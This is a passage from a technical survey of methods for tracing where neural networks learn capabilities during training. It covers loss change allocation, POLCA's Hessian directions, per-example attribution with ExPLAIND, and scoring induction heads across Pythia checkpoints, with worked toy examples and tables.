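Lan and colleagues suspected that ResNet-20's last layer raised the loss because its updates were slightly out of sync with those of the other layers. With their momentum setting of 0.9, each update relies on gradients that are on average nine steps old. They lowered the momentum of the last layer alone, reducing this average age one step at a time to zero. The layer's total effect shifted almost linearly from raising the loss to lowering it, while the neighbouring layers helped less and eventually began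 to raise the loss. This is good evidence for their explanation, and it shows that optimiser settings can move credit between layers of the same architecture.

Lan and colleagues also looked at when each layer learned. For each class of digit, they found the 20 largest peaks in each layer's contribution to lowering the loss. The three layers of the fully connected network often peaked on exactly the same step, an average of 9.4 times. When they shifted each layer's peaks at random by up to two steps, the average dropped to 0.4. Peaks in the gradients alone followed a clearly different pattern. The parameters' movement is the same for every class, so it cannot by itself explain peaks that differ between classes. They concluded that the synchrony comes from gradient and movement together. If language models behave the same way, several layers will peak at once, so the timing of a peak will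 do little to identify which layer learned something.

### Cost and cheaper estimates

The corrected method takes a lot of computation because it needs the gradient on the whole training set at every step. For ResNet-20, which has only 273,066 parameters, the extra gradients took 18 to 20 seconds per step on one GPU, or a little over a day for a run of 5,000 steps. The results also take up a lot of storage. AllCNN, with 1.4 million parameters, produced about 6 megabytes per step. At the same rate per parameter, a model with a billion parameters would produce around 600 terabytes over the 143,000 steps of a Pythia run, unless the researcher summed the values within each component before saving them.

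A version of the calculation that needs much less computation already existed. Two years earlier, Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, had used the same integral to stop networks from forgetting old tasks as they learned new ones. Their method, synaptic intelligence, keeps a running total of gradient times movement for each parameter. At the end of a task, it divides each total by the squared distance the parameter moved to measure the parameter's importance. Training on the next task then penalizes changes to important parameters. On MNIST with the digits introduced two at a time, accuracy on the earliest digits fell only slightly by the end, whereas it fell to chance without the penalty.

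Synaptic intelligence adds almost no computation because it reuses the minibatch gradients that training computes anyway. Zenke and colleagues acknowledged that the noise in those gradients leads to overestimates, and Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, explained why. Let $g$ be the true gradient for one parameter and $\sigma$ the noise from the choice of minibatch. With a learning rate of 1, and leaving out the minus sign, the parameter moves by $g+\sigma$, so the correct product of gradient and movement is $g(g+\sigma)$, which averages $g^2$. But if the same minibatch supplies the gradient estimate, the product becomes $(g+\sigma)^2$, which averages $g^2+\sigma^2$. The optimiser moved the parameter to reduce the loss on that minibatch, so measuring the benefit on the same minibatch exaggerates it. In Benzing's experiments, the bias was five to six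 times as large as the rest of the estimate.

Benzing then tested which part of the estimate prevented forgetting. On a sequence of MNIST tasks, a version that kept only the bias did as well as the full method, with an average accuracy of 97.2 per cent, while the unbiased version reached 96.3 per cent. On CIFAR images, the figures were 75.1 and 72.5 per cent. Synaptic intelligence therefore seems to succeed because the noise tracks how sensitive the network is to each parameter, so its success is not evidence that the path integral finds the parameters responsible for the learning. *Affect and Effect* (2026), which examines methods of this kind on recordings of brain activity, adds that with Adam the noise keeps accumulating, so a parameter's score depends on when training stopped.

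The noise averages out if one minibatch determines how the parameters move and a second, independent one is used to compute the gradient. Benzing suggested this as a way to run LCA on larger models. It removes the bias due to noise but not the error due to curvature, and Benzing's unbiased first-order totals still overstated the fall in loss.

In *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) took a similar approach with a transformer that translated between English and German. They drew a fresh minibatch for the gradient at each step and averaged the results over 15 steps, which only doubled the training time. To test this shortcut, they trained on a sample of 10,000 sentences, small enough to compute the gradient on all of it. The two methods ranked the parts of the model in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.905. However,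 their formula uses only the gradient at the start of each step, so this agreement is little help in judging the error from curvature.

In Zhu and colleagues' results, the last layers of the encoder, which reads the source sentence, and of the decoder, which writes the translation, were among the largest contributors. The word embeddings, vectors that represent individual words, contributed very little, mostly through frequent words. They suggest that the embeddings score low because training updates them less often. But the scores are averages per parameter, so a large table of embeddings for mostly rare words will have a low average even if its total contribution is substantial.

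### Using the loss of one capability

The results so far concern the overall training loss. To trace one capability, a researcher can use the same parameter movements but take the gradients from that capability's own loss. The derivation still applies because it holds for any differentiable function of the parameters. Accuracy won't work because small changes in the parameters usually leave it unchanged, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

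Lan and colleagues computed LCA separately for each class of digit. They found that some neurons in the first layer had specialised in one or two classes, and one of them contributed mostly to recognising zeros.

To study forgetting, Wiewel and Yang (2019), in *Localizing Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, trained a small image classifier on one task and then on another. During the second stage, they multiplied each parameter's movement by its gradient on the first task's loss and summed the products. The parameters with the largest positive totals contributed most to the forgetting. When both tasks used the same output layer and the second introduced new digits, the damage increased towards the output. When the second task used the same digits with their pixels scrambled, or pictures of clothing with a separate output layer, the damage per unit was about even across the later layers.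 In all three cases, changes to the second layer's main weights slightly lowered the loss on the old task on average. The results come from ten runs of a single small architecture, and Wiewel and Yang warn against generalising from them.

The same approach should work for induction heads. A researcher would prepare a fixed set of random sequences, each repeated once, and define the loss as the average over tokens in the second copy. For each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, they would compute the gradient of this loss at both ends and at the midpoint, then take a weighted average of the three. They would multiply each parameter's average gradient by the change in that parameter and add up the results for each attention head and MLP block. The total across all parameters should match the measured change in the loss. If it does not, the interval needs more intermediate points.

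Two of the difficulties described earlier become much smaller in this setting. Computing the gradient takes little compute because it uses perhaps a few hundred sequences instead of the whole training set. Benzing's bias does not arise because those sequences play no part in choosing the updates. The problem of general improvement remains, since a change that makes the model better at everything will also lower the loss on repeated text. The researcher can handle this by subtracting the loss on the first copy from the loss on the second. The LCA of the difference between two losses is the difference between their LCAs, so any contribution that lowers both losses equally cancels out.

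Even a loss restricted to one task can combine different things. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, taught three small language models to classify the sentiment of a text with a one-word answer, and then to classify news by topic. They split the loss on the old task into two parts:

$$-\log p(y\mid x)=-\log p(y\mid x,\,Y\in S)-\log p(S\mid x)$$

Here $S$ is the set of answers that belong to the old task. The first term measures how well the model chooses among those answers, and the second measures how much probability it gives to the set as a whole. The second term rose in all 18 runs, while the first fell in 16 of them. All the models had become less likely to give either answer, but most had become better at telling positive from negative texts. In three of the Pythia runs, accuracy dropped to zero, but the model still ranked the right answer above the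 wrong one for 63 to 81 per cent of the texts. LCA on the undivided loss would have mixed the parameters responsible for these opposite changes.

Ruscio and colleagues used the same product of gradient and movement, but they divided the movement by its source in the optimiser instead of by parameter. In all 13 runs they analysed this way, momentum from earlier gradients contributed to the loss of probability for the old answers, while the current gradient worked against it. First-order sums can be misleading for a single capability, evidently because small errors on many steps can add up to more than the effect itself. In one Pythia run, the sum predicted that the second term would fall by 0.46, but it rose by 0.14. The first-order estimate did much better on individual steps, where it accounted for most of the change in 17 of the 19 large increases in total loss that passed their numerical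 checks in the main sample for two of the models.

### Parameters that depend on each other

Suppose now that the gradients are exact and the steps very small. It is still unclear how far LCA shows where a capability was learned. Consider this loss:

$$L=1-\theta_1\theta_2$$

Training moves the parameters from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the loss falls from 1 to 0. The two parameters play identical roles, and neither lowers the loss without the other. The gradient is $(-\theta_2,-\theta_1)$. If $\theta_1$ moves first, its gradient is zero because $\theta_2$ is still zero, so it gets no credit. Then $\theta_2$ moves with a gradient of −1 and gets credit for the whole fall. If the order is reversed, $\theta_1$ gets all the credit. If they move together along the diagonal, each gets half.

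| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Share of $\theta_1$ | Share of $\theta_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\theta_1$ first, then $\theta_2$ | 0 | −1 |
| $\theta_2$ first, then $\theta_1$ | −1 | 0 |
| Both together | −½ | −½ |

Every path between two points gives the same total, but different paths generally divide it differently. This problem is well known in mathematics and economics, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) discuss it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* for an integral of the same form that divides a network's output among its inputs. In *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020) identify that the path makes no difference when the function is a sum of terms that each depend on a single variable. The earlier example, $\tfrac12\theta_1^2+2\theta_2^2$, is such a function, so its shares of −0.18 and −1.5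 would be the same on any path from (1, 1) to (0.8, 0.5).

When parameters interact, the difference in their shares between two paths depends on the mixed derivative $\partial^2L/\partial\theta_1\partial\theta_2$. With two parameters, each share differs by the integral of this derivative over the area between the paths, ignoring sign. For $1-\theta_1\theta_2$, the derivative is −1 everywhere. The first two paths in the table enclose a square of area 1, so each parameter's share differs by 1 between them. The diagonal encloses an area of 1/2 with either of the other paths, so the shares differ by 1/2.

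Parameters in a transformer interact strongly. An induction circuit is much like the product $\theta_1\theta_2$, because it needs both of its heads. If the previous-token head forms first, LCA on repeated text will attribute most of the fall in loss to the induction head. Ablation treats the two heads alike. In the toy example, setting either parameter to zero at the end of training returns the loss to 1, so each appears responsible for the entire improvement, and the two effects add up to twice the actual fall.

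This sensitivity to order is useful because it lets LCA identify which change completed the capability, given what the network already had. But this requires the actual training path, and public checkpoints provide only scattered points along it. Suppose that training moved $\theta_1$ first and then $\theta_2$, but the developers saved checkpoints only at (0, 0) and (1, 1). Integrating along the straight line between them gives each parameter half of the credit. The total is correct, but the split is for a path that training never took. A checkpoint at (1, 0) would have shown the true order. The first-order formula gets even the total wrong. Both gradients are zero at (0, 0), so it assigns no credit although the loss has fallen by 1.

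The straight line is still a reasonable choice when nothing better is available. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two variables with the same role and the same starting and ending values. *Restoring without Forgetting* (2026), on networks that repair damaged images, integrates along a straight line between two sets of weights. POLCA, the variant that Kangaslahti and colleagues use to find hidden breakthroughs, also works from one checkpoint to the next, but with directions instead of single parameters. None of these methods can recover the order of events between two checkpoints, which are usually 1,000 steps apart in the Pythia models.

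### When one parameter takes over from another

A second toy example shows a different limitation, which remains even if a researcher has saved every step. A model predicts $u+v$, the correct answer is 1, and the loss is $(1-u-v)^2$. Both parameters start at 0. First, $u$ rises to 1 while $v$ stays at 0. The loss falls from 1 to 0, and $u$ gets all the credit for the fall. Then $u$ gradually returns to 0 as $v$ rises to 1, while their sum stays at 1.

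During this second stage the prediction is always right, so the loss stays at zero. Both gradients are also zero, so LCA assigns nothing to either parameter. Over all of training, LCA therefore attributes the entire fall in loss to $u$. Ablating the final model gives the opposite result. Setting $v$ to zero raises the loss to 1, while setting $u$ to zero changes nothing because $u$ is already zero. Both results are correct, because LCA shows which parameter learned the task and ablation shows which one performs it now.

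The loss on this task has no slope in the direction of the exchange, so something else must cause the exchange. Weight decay, which penalises large parameters, would take the model halfway, because on the line $u+v=1$ the sum of squares $u^2+v^2$ is smallest when both are ½. Completing the exchange would require another influence, such as a second task that requires $u$ for a different purpose.

If the exchange happens in coarser steps, LCA registers it, but the result is misleading. Suppose that $v$ rises by 0.1 before $u$ falls by 0.1, and that this happens ten times. Each rise pushes the prediction up to 1.1 and the loss up to 0.01, which adds 0.01 to the total for $v$. Each fall of $u$ then corrects the error, which subtracts 0.01 from the total for $u$. By the end, the total for $u$ is −1.1 and the total for $v$ is +0.1, so $v$ appears to have done slight harm even though it is now the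 only parameter that performs the task.

A replacement like this is the simplest case of turnover, in which a capability persists while the parts that implement it change. A researcher could not detect it from the loss curve or LCA, but could by repeating the ablation at successive checkpoints. Just after the model learns the task using $u$, removing $u$ raises the loss to 1 and removing $v$ has no effect. Halfway through the replacement, removing either one raises the loss to 0.25, and by the end only removing $v$ raises it.

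## Attributing the loss to directions, examples and training steps

In the earlier example, the loss $1-\theta_1\theta_2$ falls only once both parameters have moved, yet LCA credits whichever moves second. The difficulty comes from treating each parameter as a separate unit. One can describe the same movement with two other coordinates, one for the parameters moving together and one for their moving apart:

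$$u=\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{\theta_1-\theta_2}{\sqrt2}$$

The loss then becomes $1-\tfrac12u^2+\tfrac12v^2$. Each term depends on a single coordinate, so the shares no longer depend on the path. Here is the path on which $\theta_1$ moves first:

| Stage | Change in loss | Share of $u$ | Share of $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta_1$ moves from 0 to 1 | 0 | −¼ | +¼ |
| $\theta_2$ moves from 0 to 1 | −1 | −¾ | −¼ |
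| Total | −1 | −1 | 0 |

All of the change in loss is attributed to the parameters moving together, and the totals would be the same if $\theta_2$ had moved first. Learning a skill in a real network may require thousands of parameters to move together.

A single example may also need several skills. In 457 + 268 = 725, getting the tens digit right requires adding 5 and 6 and carrying 1 from the ones. The loss on that digit can fall when the model learns either skill, and the loss curve alone does not show which. POLCA, Kangaslahti and colleagues' method, addresses both problems by splitting the loss on each example among directions in parameter space. A direction is a way of changing all the parameters in fixed proportions.

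### Choosing directions by their curvature

POLCA finds its directions with the Hessian, a table with one row and one column for each parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss's slope with respect to the row's parameter changes as the column's parameter changes. An eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction in which a small movement changes the gradient only along that direction. Its eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along it, so a large positive eigenvalue means the loss curves sharply upward. In the example above, the directions of $u$ and $v$ are the eigenvectors, with eigenvalues −1 and +1.

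If a loss is exactly quadratic, the eigenvectors of its Hessian separate it into independent terms. A network's Hessian changes during training, so the separation is only approximate and gets worse further from the checkpoint where the researcher computed the eigenvectors.

Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore collect directions throughout training. At the first checkpoint, they take the Hessian's eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. At each later checkpoint, they remove the part of the Hessian that lies along the directions already collected and take the top eigenvector of what remains, so all the directions are at right angles to one another. Finally, they drop any direction along which the average loss rose over training, because it probably reflects oscillation.

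The Hessian of even a small language model is too large to write out. A model with 9 million parameters has a Hessian with 81 trillion entries. But finding the top eigenvectors only requires multiplying the Hessian by vectors, which software can do without storing the matrix.

### Splitting the loss on each example

For an example $x$, a direction $b$ of length 1 and two successive checkpoints, the calculation is

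$$\mathrm{POLCA}(x,b;\theta^t)=\langle b,\nabla L(x;\theta^t)\rangle\,m+\tfrac12\,\lambda_t(x,b)\,m^2,\qquad m=\langle b,\theta^{t+1}-\theta^t\rangle$$

Here $m$ is the distance the model moved along $b$. The first term is LCA's product of slope and movement, applied to a direction instead of a parameter. The second term corrects for the curvature $\lambda_t(x,b)$ of that example's loss along $b$.

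This correction would give the right answer in the earlier case with checkpoints only at (0, 0) and (1, 1), where the first-order term is zero. The model moves a distance of $\sqrt2$ along $u$, and the curvature in that direction is −1, so the second term is $\tfrac12\times(-1)\times2=-1$, which is the true change.

Computing the curvature separately for every example would take too long, so Kangaslahti and colleagues take the curvature of the average loss and scale it by how much each example's gradient along $b$ changed compared with the average gradient. This shortcut assumes that each example's loss has the same eigenvectors as the average loss, which they concede is unlikely.

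Adding up the values over time gives each example one curve per direction, called its projected loss. For each direction, the method discards the examples whose projected loss rose and clusters the rest by the similarity of their curves, leaving outliers unassigned. Examples whose loss drops at the same time along the same direction presumably depend on the same skill. Each direction has its own clusters, so one example can belong to several.

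### Recovering the skill of carrying

The first test used a task where the skills are known. Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a 3-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers, and tracked its loss on the 5,000 output digits of 1,250 sums. They computed values along 50 directions every 20 steps of a 10,000-step run.

Clustering the ordinary loss curves mostly grouped the digits by position, because the model learns the positions at different times. It did not separate the digits that need a carry from those that don't, but POLCA did. The table gives the share of carrying digits in each method's purest cluster, and the share of clusters with hidden breakthroughs (those that start, on average, after step 1,000).

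| Curves used for clustering | Purest carrying cluster | Clusters with hidden breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact loss | 0.514 | 0% |
| LCA, 50 largest parameters | 0.792 | 1.9% |
| Squared gradient along POLCA's directions | 0.664 | 28.4% |
| POLCA with random directions | 0.902 | 3.1% |
| POLCA without the curvature term | 0.948 | 30.7% |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 35.5% |

With random digits, a little under half of the tens and hundreds digits receive a carry, so a purity of 0.514 is hardly better than chance. The exact loss also gives only one set of clusters, whereas POLCA has up to 50 directions in which a pure cluster could appear. That advantage is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since POLCA's three purest clusters all score above 0.9. The purest contained about 74 per cent of the carrying digits, not counting those the algorithm marked as outliers.

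The comparison with LCA is weak because Kangaslahti and colleagues gave LCA only the 50 parameters that were largest at the end of training, out of 9 million. Random directions, which each involve all the parameters, scored 0.902, so much of POLCA's advantage in finding the carrying digits seems to come from combining many parameters, and less from choosing the combination well. The choice of directions matters much more for hidden breakthroughs, which almost disappeared with random directions. Computing the same Hessian directions with the checkpoints in shuffled order still gave 30.4 per cent, so the exact order of construction is not critical.

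The result for random directions also helps to rule out the possibility that the hidden breakthroughs are an artefact of noise. The breakthrough formula would mostly give dates after step 1,000 when applied to pure noise, so if noise explained the hidden breakthroughs, random directions should presumably have produced many too.

### What a hidden breakthrough can mean

A breakthrough can appear along one direction without the model suddenly getting better at anything. In the table at the start of this section, the loss stays at 1 while $\theta_1$ moves, but it falls by a quarter along $u$ and rises by a quarter along $v$. A researcher who looked only at $u$ would see progress that had no effect on the output.

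That progress was still real, because changing $\theta_2$ could not have reduced the loss without it. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (Naidu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in trained networks. Probes showed that models had learned intermediate steps of a computation before the loss began to fall, and ablation showed that individual features of this kind were necessary for the task. LCA would give the parameters behind such a feature little or no credit at the time they moved. POLCA might register them if its directions include one like $u$. A researcher would still need an ablation or patching experiment to tell preparation from cancellation.

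### Grammatical clusters in English

Kangaslahti and colleagues then trained a 3-layer model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. They computed 30 directions and dropped four because the average loss rose along them. To label the clusters automatically, they looked for parts of speech shared by the predicted token and the three tokens before it. Of the 26 remaining directions, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple label. They refined these labels by reading the ten examples nearest each cluster's centre.

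In one cluster, the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, two clusters moved in opposite ways. One contained appositives, noun phrases that rename the thing just mentioned, as in "Paris, the capital". The other contained phrases that look similar but do a different job, such as items in a list. The clusters changed suddenly along their directions while the ordinary loss on the same tokens was smooth. Clustering the ordinary loss found only breakthroughs very early in training and one simple skill, continuing a noun split into several tokens.

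This is weaker evidence than the addition experiment, because there is no list of the skills an English model should learn. The labels use parts of speech, so they can reveal little besides grammar. Kangaslahti and colleagues also acknowledge that the refined versions are hard to verify automatically. The experiment still shows that the method can suggest skills nobody had thought to test for.

### Whether the sharpest directions are the right ones

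POLCA's choice of directions draws on *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018). That paper found that early in training the gradient comes to lie mostly within the space spanned by a few top eigenvectors, about as many as there are classes in the data, and suggested that learning may happen mostly in that space.

Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) tested and rejected that suggestion in *Does SGD really happen in tiny subspaces?* When they restricted each update to the sharp directions, the training loss stopped falling. When they used only the remaining directions, the loss fell just as it did in ordinary training. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports that the loss also stops falling when a partly trained network is switched to updates along only the sharp directions. The gradient is large along these directions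 because the model keeps bouncing between the walls of a narrow valley, and most of that movement cancels out.

The two-parameter example has the same feature. The direction with the largest positive eigenvalue is $v$, which contributes nothing overall, while $u$ accounts for the whole fall in loss, so an algorithm that kept only $v$ would miss all of the learning.

Kangaslahti and colleagues accept that the very top eigenvectors probably reflect oscillation. To deal with this, they add directions from later checkpoints and drop those along which the loss rose. The clusters suggest that this works well enough to separate some skills. But 50 directions cover very little of a space with 9 million dimensions, so the changes in loss along them need not add up to the actual change. Unlike LCA's shares, they cannot fully account for where the improvement came from. An eigenvector may also mix several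 skills, which directions that are not at right angles might separate better. Kangaslahti and colleagues regard the best choice of directions as an open question.

One alternative is to learn the directions from the gradients. Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, computed a gradient for each of 5,000 fine-tuning examples in a 4-billion-parameter model, and looked for 500 directions such that a few of them could approximate any one gradient. Most of the directions were noise or vague mixtures, but some corresponded to kinds of task, such as arithmetic or correcting grammar. Moving the model's weights along one of these directions raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33 to 94 per cent, and moving them the opposite way reduced it to zero. This is direct evidence that the direction affects the behaviour, and the same test would be worth running on POLCA's directions. Rosser's method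 does not show when the behaviour developed, because all the gradients came from a model that had already been fine-tuned.

### From a direction to a component

A POLCA direction has an entry for every parameter in the model, so finding a direction for carrying doesn't show which layer or attention head learned to carry. Kangaslahti and colleagues write that splitting the loss by direction makes it possible to find where in the weights a breakthrough occurs, but their experiments go only as far as clustering examples.

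There is a simple way to go further. A direction $b$ has length 1, so its squared entries add up to 1, and the share that lies in a component $C$ is

$$\sum_{i\in C} b_i^2$$

A direction with the entries 0.8 and 0.6, for instance, lies 64 per cent in the first parameter and 36 per cent in the second. Large components tend to have large shares just because they have more entries. *Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2023) corrects for this by comparing each layer's share with its fraction of the parameters. In the small network it examines, the first layer has about 93 per cent of the parameters, but the sharpest directions lie disproportionately in the later layers.

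Li, Zhou and Xu (2026) also calculated these shares for a small transformer in *Weight-norm Criticality*, to explain sudden spikes in the training loss. The sharpest direction lay mostly in the MLP blocks, and increasingly so as training went on. Turning off weight decay for those blocks greatly reduced the number of spikes, so in this case the components with the largest share did affect the spikes.

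Meterez, Nair and colleagues made the same calculation for a language model with 150 million parameters in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026). At small and medium batch sizes, the sharpest directions lay largely in the unembedding, the final layer that converts the residual stream into logits. These directions numbered about 8,000, roughly the size of the vocabulary. The remaining directions were spread over the layers in proportion to each layer's size.

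Neither group connected the shares to a particular capability, and the results from Meterez and colleagues suggest that doing so might reveal little about where it was learned. If POLCA's directions behaved the same way in a model of that size, the squared entries would point to the unembedding for almost any skill, or to no particular layer.

The squared entries also show only where a direction lies, and a component may have a large share of it without having moved. Dividing the movement $m$ itself might work better. Each component contributes $\sum_{i\in C} b_i(\theta_i^{t+1}-\theta_i^t)$ to $m$, and multiplying this by the slope along $b$ gives the component's part of the first-order term. This brings back some of the dependence on order. If $\theta_1$ moves first in the opening example, it gets a quarter of the credit along $u$ and $\theta_2$ gets three quarters, which is still less distorted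 than LCA's split, where $\theta_1$ gets none and $\theta_2$ gets all.

Scale is the other obstacle. Meterez and colleagues used 1,200 vectors to resolve the Hessian in detail, which took about 750 gigabytes of memory at each checkpoint. POLCA needs only one new direction per checkpoint, and 50 directions for a billion-parameter model would take up about 200 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Frequent checkpoints may be harder to obtain. Kangaslahti and colleagues used one every 20 steps for addition and every 200 for English, and they expect fewer checkpoints to blur the clusters, which is a problem for public suites such as Pythia.

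### Reading the gradients of single training examples

POLCA sorts the examples used to test the model. Researchers can also identify which training examples moved the parameters. In an early attempt with 3-layer language models trained on Wikipedia text, researchers computed a separate gradient for every training passage and recorded the change it made to each parameter. They kept the 1,000 largest changes at each step, then looked for words that were unusually common in the passages that had strongly changed a given neuron.

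One neuron in the last layer changed sharply whenever a passage contained the word "war", though it had not stood out from its activations alone. In cases where the model predicted "war" with the neuron, without it, or both, removing the neuron changed the prediction 56 per cent of the time. But removing it affected predictions of "film" just as often, and the training record had not shown this.

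The approach had little success elsewhere. It linked only 23 neurons, about 2 per cent of those in the MLP blocks, to particular words, and most of these neurons were in later layers. It found nothing for attention heads. Selecting the largest changes ignores the slope of the loss and misses any skill that depends on small changes to many parameters. The record took up 882 gigabytes, even though the models were small and it left out the embeddings.

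### Dividing a prediction among parameters, steps and examples

Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, put the tracing of training examples on a firmer footing. Their method starts from the fact that an optimiser's step is a sum. With AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, each parameter's movement is a weighted sum of the gradients from the current batch and, through momentum, from earlier ones, plus a small shrinkage from the weight decay. If one takes as given how the optimiser rescales each parameter's step, the movement divides exactly among the training examples. The change in the model's output $f$ on an input $x$ over $N$ steps is then

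$$f(x;\theta^N)-f(x;\theta^0)=\sum_{s}\sum_{i}\bar g_{s,i}(x)\Big(\sum_k\delta_{s,i,k}+\rho_{s,i}\Big)$$

Here $\bar g_{s,i}(x)$ is the output's average slope with respect to parameter $i$ during step $s$, $\delta_{s,i,k}$ is the part of that parameter's movement due to training example $k$, and $\rho_{s,i}$ is the part due to weight decay. Suppose a parameter moves by −0.3, made up of −0.4 from one example, +0.15 from another and −0.05 from weight decay. If a logit's average slope with respect to that parameter is −2, this movement raises the logit by 0.6, made up of +0.8 from the first example, −0.3 from the second and +0.1 from weight decay.

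A researcher can add up these scores in any grouping, such as one layer over a thousand steps or one class of training examples through one attention head. The sum is exact apart from numerical error in the average slope. With slopes measured at 100 points along each step, the sums reproduced every classification by two small image classifiers and a transformer trained on modular addition. With only 10 points, agreement for the transformer dropped to 75 per cent.

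This is LCA's integral, except that it is also divided among examples, so interacting parameters make it depend on the path in the same way. However, Eichin and colleagues apply it mainly to the output rather than the loss, which changes the result when one parameter takes over from another. In the earlier example of a model that predicts $u+v$ (two parameters, unrelated to the coordinates above), LCA gave $u$ all the credit even though $v$ had replaced it. Unlike the slope of the loss, the slope of the output with respect to each parameter is always 1. Over the whole run, $u$ therefore gains 1 and loses it again, for a total of 0, while $v$ gains 1, which agrees with what ablation shows at the end. Scores for separate stages of training would show the exchange as opposite contributions from $u$ and $v$ that cancel out.

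On modular addition, Eichin and colleagues found that the output layer had the most influence while the network was memorising. The influence of the attention and MLP layers peaked next, as the general solution formed. Late in training, when accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply, the embedding and output layers adjusted to the representation that the middle layers had already built. To check this, the researchers copied the attention layer and the first half of the MLP from the finished network into new networks that were otherwise randomly initialised. The new networks solved unseen sums within about 200 training steps, whereas the original had needed more than 1,900.

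The scores for training examples have less support. Eichin and colleagues tested whether the scores predict the effect of removing examples by retraining image classifiers on parts of the data. On one dataset, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was only 0.06, about the same as for two established methods. The scores describe how examples contributed to one training run, and a network that had never seen a given example might have learned the same thing from others. Eichin and colleagues say the framework is not designed to provide causal explanations.

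Computing time limits this method too. Computing the scores for the small models took about 20 hours on a GPU, several times as long as training them. For EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, Eichin and colleagues had 37 public checkpoints but no record of the steps between them. At each checkpoint, they drew a new batch with the same mix of languages as the original data, simulated one update, and divided up the resulting change in loss on other text. Until about step 60,000, most of the improvement came from the MLP blocks. After that, the attention layers and the lower and middle layers contributed more.

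The scores matched the simulated changes in loss to within about one part in 10,000, but this confirms only the arithmetic for those 37 updates. Lan and colleagues showed in image classifiers that a single step can reveal little about a whole run. The smooth trend from one checkpoint to the next is some evidence that these steps were typical, although the momentum part of each update kept switching between lowering and raising the loss. The experiment measured loss on general text in 35 languages. The same method could be applied unchanged to the loss on one capability, but 37 simulated steps could easily miss a skill that formed between two checkpoints.

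## Following attention heads and circuits from one checkpoint to the next

A researcher can run the same tests on every checkpoint to find out what each component was doing at that point in training. The researcher chooses a task with clean and corrupted inputs, scores every attention head, and searches for the circuit, then ablates it and compares the drop in performance with the drop from removing random heads. Dividing the loss among parameters or directions reveals little about what each component was doing.

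### Clean and corrupted inputs

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) tests subject–verb agreement with pairs of prompts. "The keys on the cabinet" should be followed by "are", and its corrupted partner, "The key on the cabinet", should be followed by "is". Only one word differs, so any difference in the model's activations must come from that word. The score is the probability of verbs that agree with the subject minus the probability of those that don't.

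The size of the contrast depends on how the prompt is corrupted. In another common task, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer and reverses the sign of the logit difference. Changing it to a third name makes the two original names about equally likely, so the difference drops to around zero. Either corruption works if the prompt pairs stay the same at every checkpoint. Otherwise, a change in the prompts could be mistaken for a change in the circuit.

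### Scoring every head

The standard test for induction heads needs no corrupted inputs. The researcher gives the model a random sequence of $n$ tokens twice in a row. The prefix-matching score is a head's average attention, over the second copy, to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence:

$$\mathrm{PM}=\frac1n\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n}\alpha(i,\;i-n+1)$$

where $\alpha(i,j)$ is the head's attention from position $i$ to position $j$. Here is an invented example with the sequence K R M T K R M T:

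| Current position | Required position | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (K) | 2 (R) | 0.7 |
| 6 (R) | 3 (M) | 0.6 |
| 7 (M) | 4 (T) | 0.8 |
| 8 (T) | 5 (K) | 0.5 |

The score is 0.65. A head that spread its attention evenly would get 0.16 on such a short sequence, but only about 0.014 with the 50 tokens that Aoyama and colleagues normally use.

Prefix matching measures only where a head attends. To check for copying, researchers pass the head's output directly through the model's final layer and see whether it raises the logit of the attended token. Olsson and colleagues found a few heads in their larger models that attended to the right token but lowered its logit. The check ignores the head's effects through later layers, so a low score does not prove that the head is useless.

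Selectivity is the ratio of a head's attention at the required position to a baseline for other positions. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) measures it on 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each sequence contains random filler, the token pair AB, more filler, and a final A. The required position is that of B.

Xu describes two baselines. The formula uses 1/255, the attention that each other position would get if the head spread it evenly. A worked example instead uses the average attention that the other positions actually received. The choice makes a large difference for strongly specialised heads:

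| Attention to B | Selectivity, fixed baseline | Selectivity, measured baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51 | 64 |
| 0.6 | 153 | 383 |
| 0.9 | 230 | 2,295 |

With the fixed baseline, selectivity cannot exceed 255 on these sequences. Xu reports a head with a selectivity of 27,776 for the previous token, so the published values evidently use the measured baseline. At very high values, selectivity exaggerates differences between heads, since raising attention from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubles the ratio.

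Xu counts a head as part of the induction circuit if its selectivity is at least 50, which corresponds to a sixth to a fifth of its attention. This threshold came from Pythia 410M, where removing all the heads above it reduced accuracy on the test to zero. In the final Pythia 1B, three heads meet the threshold, and removing them has 94 per cent of the effect of removing a larger group selected with a lower threshold.

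Chance rarely produces such a high value. When Xu measured attention to random positions at five checkpoints of Pythia 1B, the 99th percentile stayed between about 1.5 and 2.1. But the largest value was 768, so a single high score is worth checking on new sequences. Xu had to use 32-bit arithmetic for the earliest checkpoints because some attention values were too small for 16-bit numbers, which made the ratios undefined.

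### Finding the circuit

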